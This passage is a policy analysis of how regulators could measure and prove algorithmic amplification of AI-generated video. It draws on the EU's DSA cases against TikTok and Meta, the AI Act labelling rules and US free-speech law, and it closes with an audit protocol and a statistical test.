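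In July the European Commission reached similar findings about Meta, explained in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to base its recommendations less on engagement. In both cases the Commission relied on the companies' risk assessments, internal documents and data, their answers to formal questions, published research and interviews with experts.

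The November case against TikTok comes closest to being about amplification. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the investigators studied some 20,000 videos and consulted specialists in mental health and in how such feeds are built. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. One official said the team had enough information without the exact algorithm.

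Neither the press releases nor the officials' reported remarks mention a baseline feed or an amplification ratio. The central claim is about how the feed responds to a user, which a regulator can show without a second ranking. Baumann's bots measured this response for gaming and food videos. Officials told journalists that they keep their test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so the Commission may have made comparisons that it hasn't disclosed. It had not published even its February findings when Verfassungsblog (2026) discussed them in March.

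TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). In Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), a TikTok spokesperson says that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. The Commission disputes this, saying that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's choice. Test accounts could settle much of this disagreement.

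All three sets of findings are preliminary. If the Commission confirms one, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) estimates that this could be around ten billion euros for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

### Does a duty to assess risk make an amplification figure unnecessary?

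To establish a breach of Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, a regulator only has to show that the platform didn't look properly at a risk, and the platform's own report can be enough. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds a clear example in TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row on themes that its rules allow. It then supports its rating of the remaining risk with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. That number can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok never intended to remove.

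The same reasoning would work for AI-generated content. If a platform called election deepfakes a low risk because it had deleted 10,000 of them, a regulator could object, without needing a ratio, that the deletions don't show how many people saw the rest. EU judges have not asked for a ratio either. In its 2025 judgment on Amazon, the General Court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to import measurable criteria from financial regulation, as Julian Morgan explains in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

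Article 35 is different because it requires measures to be effective, which can only be judged by comparison. The Commission says that TikTok's measures don't reduce the repetition of similar content enough. Suppose 30 of every 100 videos in a user's feed would be about weight loss without dispersion, and 24 are with it. Dispersion has then cut exposure by a fifth. Whether that is enough is a legal judgment, but nobody can make it without knowing both numbers. The baseline here is the same ranking with dispersion switched off, which is far easier to defend than a chronological feed.

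A figure for amplification helps justify a remedy and the size of a fine, because the fine must be proportionate to the gravity of the breach. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal. If a test showed that removing that signal hardly changed how often similar videos appear, TikTok would have a strong argument that the remedy was disproportionate.

Morgan raises a more basic objection. Authorities may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to foresee what it required, and Morgan doubts that Articles 34 and 35 meet that test. Neither article mentions infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimisation, and the Commission has issued no guidelines on addictive design, though Article 35(3) allows it to. The rules are at least as unclear on AI-generated content, since Article 35 doesn't specify how much of it a recommender may show. Even with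 a perfect measurement, the regulator would have to publish its threshold before the conduct it wants to punish.

Many of these cases may end without a judgment. Morgan reads the preliminary findings as the opening of a negotiation and notes that the Commission's decision against X came about seventeen months after its preliminary findings in that case. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Commission officials say they would rather fix the problem than impose a penalty. If a case ends in a negotiated outcome, measurement matters most afterwards, for checking whether the promised change worked.

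### Labels under the AI Act

Another EU law, the AI Act, could make AI-generated items easier to identify. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect. People and organisations that use such systems professionally must disclose deepfakes. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks.

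The Act does not tell platforms how to rank marked items, but the marks could let auditors identify AI items without relying on creators' honesty. The marks can disappear when people edit or re-upload a file, though, and someone who posts for fun has no duty to disclose a deepfake. Generators outside the law's practical reach will keep producing unmarked video.

An audit that spans the December deadline should use one detection method throughout, because a rise in marked videos could come from better marking alone.

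### Obstacles in the United States

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. The majority did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to user behavior. If a platform responds to complaints about AI videos by saying that its feed simply gives people what they watch, it weakens a claim that the feed expresses the platform's own views. Evidence about how a ranking works could therefore affect how much constitutional protection it gets.

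California's SB 976, a 2024 law, bars platforms from giving minors feeds that draw on information about the user, unless a parent agrees. NetChoice, an association of technology companies, sued. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the rule on feeds. It held that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on facts that differ from platform to platform, so NetChoice couldn't argue the point on behalf of all its members. The court blocked a provision on hiding like counts from minors because that rule depended on the content of the speech. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own challenges two months later.

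The rule on feeds applies equally to every subject. A law against amplifying AI-generated videos would single out content by how it was made, and would probably face a harder legal test.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is another barrier, because it protects platforms from liability as publishers of material that others provide. Courts disagree about whether this protection covers recommendations. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that it does. In 2024 the Third Circuit held, in a case about a child who died after trying a "blackout challenge", that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. A platform that helps to make a video, as YouTube does when a user generates a Short with Veo, may also find it harder to argue that someone else provided it.

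Regulators could more easily challenge a platform's false promise to users than amplification itself. US consumer protection law lets federal and state authorities act against companies that mislead their customers, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. New York has made this kind of argument against TikTok. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* the state's claim that TikTok gave thousands of users a version of "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations, that did nothing. If a platform offered a slider for AI content that did nothing, a regulator could make the same argument without defining amplification.

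### Should the law limit reach?

In her 2021 essay, Daphne Keller questions whether platform behaviour can ever be neutral and objects to laws that restrict how far lawful speech travels. Courts treat a burden on speech much as they treat a ban, so lawmakers can't avoid First Amendment limits by regulating reach. Platforms that feared liability would also demote any content they had doubts about.

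A law that punished platforms for amplifying AI content would give them an incentive to accept the wrongful demotion of human-made posts. Suppose 10% of posts are AI-generated and a platform demotes everything its detector flags. If the detector catches 70% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, 39% of the demoted posts (4.5 of every 11.5) will be human-made.

Defenders of regulation reply that the DSA regulates how platforms manage risk and leaves reach alone. This is only partly convincing, because a company can improve its risk report by demoting whole categories of lawful posts. Defenders also suggest content-neutral rules, such as SB 976's feed rule. The EU's proposed KIDS Act takes the same approach and would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Keller herself thought content-neutral rules more promising, along with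 privacy and competition law. Content-neutral rules may well reduce the amount of AI video people see, but only as a side effect.

Cen, Mądry and Shah would tie each feed to the user's own baseline, so the government never has to choose between kinds of content. That avoids much of Keller's censorship objection, but not the problem *Moody* raises, because the platform would still have to arrange its feed as the law directs.

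Keller's argument seems strong against a cap on the reach of AI content, much weaker against a duty to describe the ranking honestly, and somewhere in between against a duty to publish measurements. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they handle categories of content such as hate speech.

### What each design can prove

Evidence from a design that is too weak to prove a breach can still justify an inquiry. The table lists the legal use best suited to each design.

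| Design | Question it answers | Access needed | Main attack by a defendant | Fitting legal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of AI items | How much AI content did these accounts see? | An ordinary account | There is no baseline, and the accounts are untypical | Opening an inquiry |
| Test accounts | How does the feed respond to a behaviour or a setting? | Many accounts that the platform doesn't ban | Bots aren't people | Opening an inquiry; testing a promise about a control |
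| Platform holdout | What does the ranking add for users today? | The platform's cooperation, or an order | The baseline is unfair, and the groups affect each other | Proving a breach; checking a remedy |
| Volunteers' feeds | What do real users see, and what do they want? | Consent and a browser extension or donated data | Volunteers are unusual, and phones are hard to cover | Opening an inquiry; supporting other proof |
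| Matched items in logs | Do AI items get more showings than similar human-made ones? | Internal logs | Unmeasured differences in quality explain the gap | Opening an inquiry; supporting other proof |
| Before-and-after comparison | What did a rule change? | Logs, dates of changes and one fixed detector | Something else changed at the same time | Testing a promise; checking a remedy |
| Laboratory test | Does a model score AI-made items higher? | The platform's own model | Other stages of ranking cancel the effect | Testing a claim that the model ignores origin |

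Test accounts are more useful for enforcement than their limits suggest, because auditors can use a platform's promise as the baseline. If TikTok tells users that its slider reduces AI content, it would have little basis for calling a test of the slider on cloned accounts arbitrary. It could still object that the auditor's accounts were in one of its own experiments. The auditor should therefore use many accounts, and a regulator should ask the platform which experiments included them.

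Matched logs that show a gap between AI and filmed videos don't support enforcement on their own, even when the numbers are as large as in the Kuaishou study, because a platform doesn't normally have to treat the two alike. The gap would matter if the platform had promised equal treatment, as YouTube has come close to doing by saying that a label doesn't limit a video's audience. Even then, the regulator would need to compare videos before and after they gain a label, since labelled and unlabelled videos differ in many other ways.

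Only the holdout measures amplification as defined while keeping the pool of content and the kinds of user the same. A regulator will therefore probably need one to prove a breach that depends on the effect of ranking. If the breach is a missing risk assessment, the platform's documents are better evidence than any of the seven designs.

### A protocol for a contested case

Suppose a video platform has promised the Commission that its main feed will show each user at most 1.25 times as much realistic AI-generated news footage as its non-profiled feed does. Such footage is AI video that viewers could mistake for a recording of a real event. The platform and threshold are invented, but a regulator could follow the same steps in most cases that depend on an amplification ratio.

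1. The regulator writes down the claim before it collects any data. The document defines the videos that count, names impressions per user per day as the outcome, fixes the non-profiled feed as the baseline and states the threshold of 1.25. The Commission has a fair reason to keep its test methods secret while a test is running. It could deposit a sealed copy with a court or an independent body, so that the platform can later check that nobody changed the plan to suit the results.

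2. The regulator asks for experiments that the platform has already run. Platforms often have them. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, reports that in 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop harmful content from flooding people's feeds, but kept about 15 million US users on the old version for up to a year. TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of how often people return. The same groups could have shown how much the change cut exposure to harmful videos, if TikTok's logs recorded what each group saw. The regulator should also ask for a dated list of every relevant change to the ranking, to avoid the confusion that Facebook's emergency measures caused in the 2020 study.

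3. If no existing experiment answers the question, the platform runs a holdout under supervision. The wording of Article 72 covers access and explanations but doesn't mention ordering an experiment, so a binding commitment from the platform, or a final decision, would be a safer legal basis. The Commission already wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, complains that the Commission hasn't explained what those tests should look like, and would prefer an independent audit that documents its results openly.

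The same TikTok experiment shows why a holdout must not withhold safety changes from minors. According to a confidential TikTok document, the group without the safety change included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. Nearly three-quarters of the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two senators demanded to know why the control groups included minors. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) quotes a court filing in which TikTok confirmed that some users may keep the original version during tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

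A supervised holdout should include only adults and leave every existing protection on. The non-profiled feed suits such a test because any user may already choose it. It could still be worse for some people, as Facebook's chronological feed showed users more untrustworthy content, so an independent board should monitor the results and be able to stop the test.

4. People who don't know which group a video came from label a random sample of impressions from each feed. They also label videos whose origin is certain, which reveals how often they are wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier detector example, that they flag 11.5% of the baseline sample and 18% of the main feed, catch 70% of the AI footage and wrongly flag 5% of other videos, so the true ratio is 2.

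The regulator then works out how wrong the labels would need to be to clear the platform. With the other error rates unchanged, the ratio would fall to 1.25 if the labellers caught 109% of the AI footage in the main feed, which is impossible, or if they caught only 46% of the AI footage in the baseline feed. The test videos should therefore include enough obscure footage of the kind found in the baseline feed to rule out the second case.

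5. The regulator reports the result against several baselines, but only the one fixed at the start decides the case. Since the promise concerns impressions per user, the ratio of shares must be multiplied by the ratio of total viewing. If people watch 10% less on the main feed, a share ratio of 2 becomes a volume ratio of 1.8. The report could add the ratios against a chronological feed, last year's ranking and a random draw from uploads, so that a court can see how much the choice matters.

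6. A statistical test decides whether the ratio exceeds the threshold. Cen and Shah proposed in 2021 that auditors should treat compliance as a hypothesis to test. The auditor starts by assuming that the platform complies, and reports a breach only if the feeds differ by more than chance would normally produce. The regulator chooses how often it will tolerate a false accusation.

For this promise, the starting assumption should be that the ratio is 1.25 or less. Testing whether it is exactly 1 would be a mistake, since with millions of users even a ratio of 1.001 can be statistically significant. If the measured ratio is 1.4, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.64, the main feed clearly amplifies the footage, but the regulator hasn't proved a breach because the interval includes 1.25. With four times as many users, the interval might shrink to between 1.29 and 1.51, and the same ratio would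 be enough to prove a breach.

Unclear cases depend on who bears the burden of proof. On the first interval, the platform is cleared if the regulator must prove that the ratio is above 1.25, but is found in breach if the platform must prove that it is below 1.25. A commitment should state who bears this burden. It should also name one main outcome, because a regulator who tests 20 categories of video at the 5% level will, on average, wrongly find one violation by a fully compliant platform.

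7. The platform's experts get the data, the labels, the code and the sealed plan, under confidentiality rules that protect users. The DSA already gives companies the right to examine the documents in the Commission's file and reply in writing. The public sees much less. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) finds DSA enforcement substantially opaque, because few public documents describe the methods, sources and results of investigations. Secrecy about a finished test is hard to justify. If the platform's experts relabel the sample and still get a ratio well above 1.25, the regulator's case becomes much stronger, and if they don't, the court should know.

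If the platform loses and changes its ranking, the regulator can repeat the test with the same plan. The platform could introduce the change in a random half of its regions two weeks before the others, which would give a fair estimate of its immediate effect. A permanent holdout on the old ranking would also make the comparison easy, but it would keep some people on a feed that the regulator has just found unlawful. The two-week comparison wouldn't show whether the makers of fake news footage later found a way around the new ranking, so the regulator should repeat the labelling in both feeds every few months.
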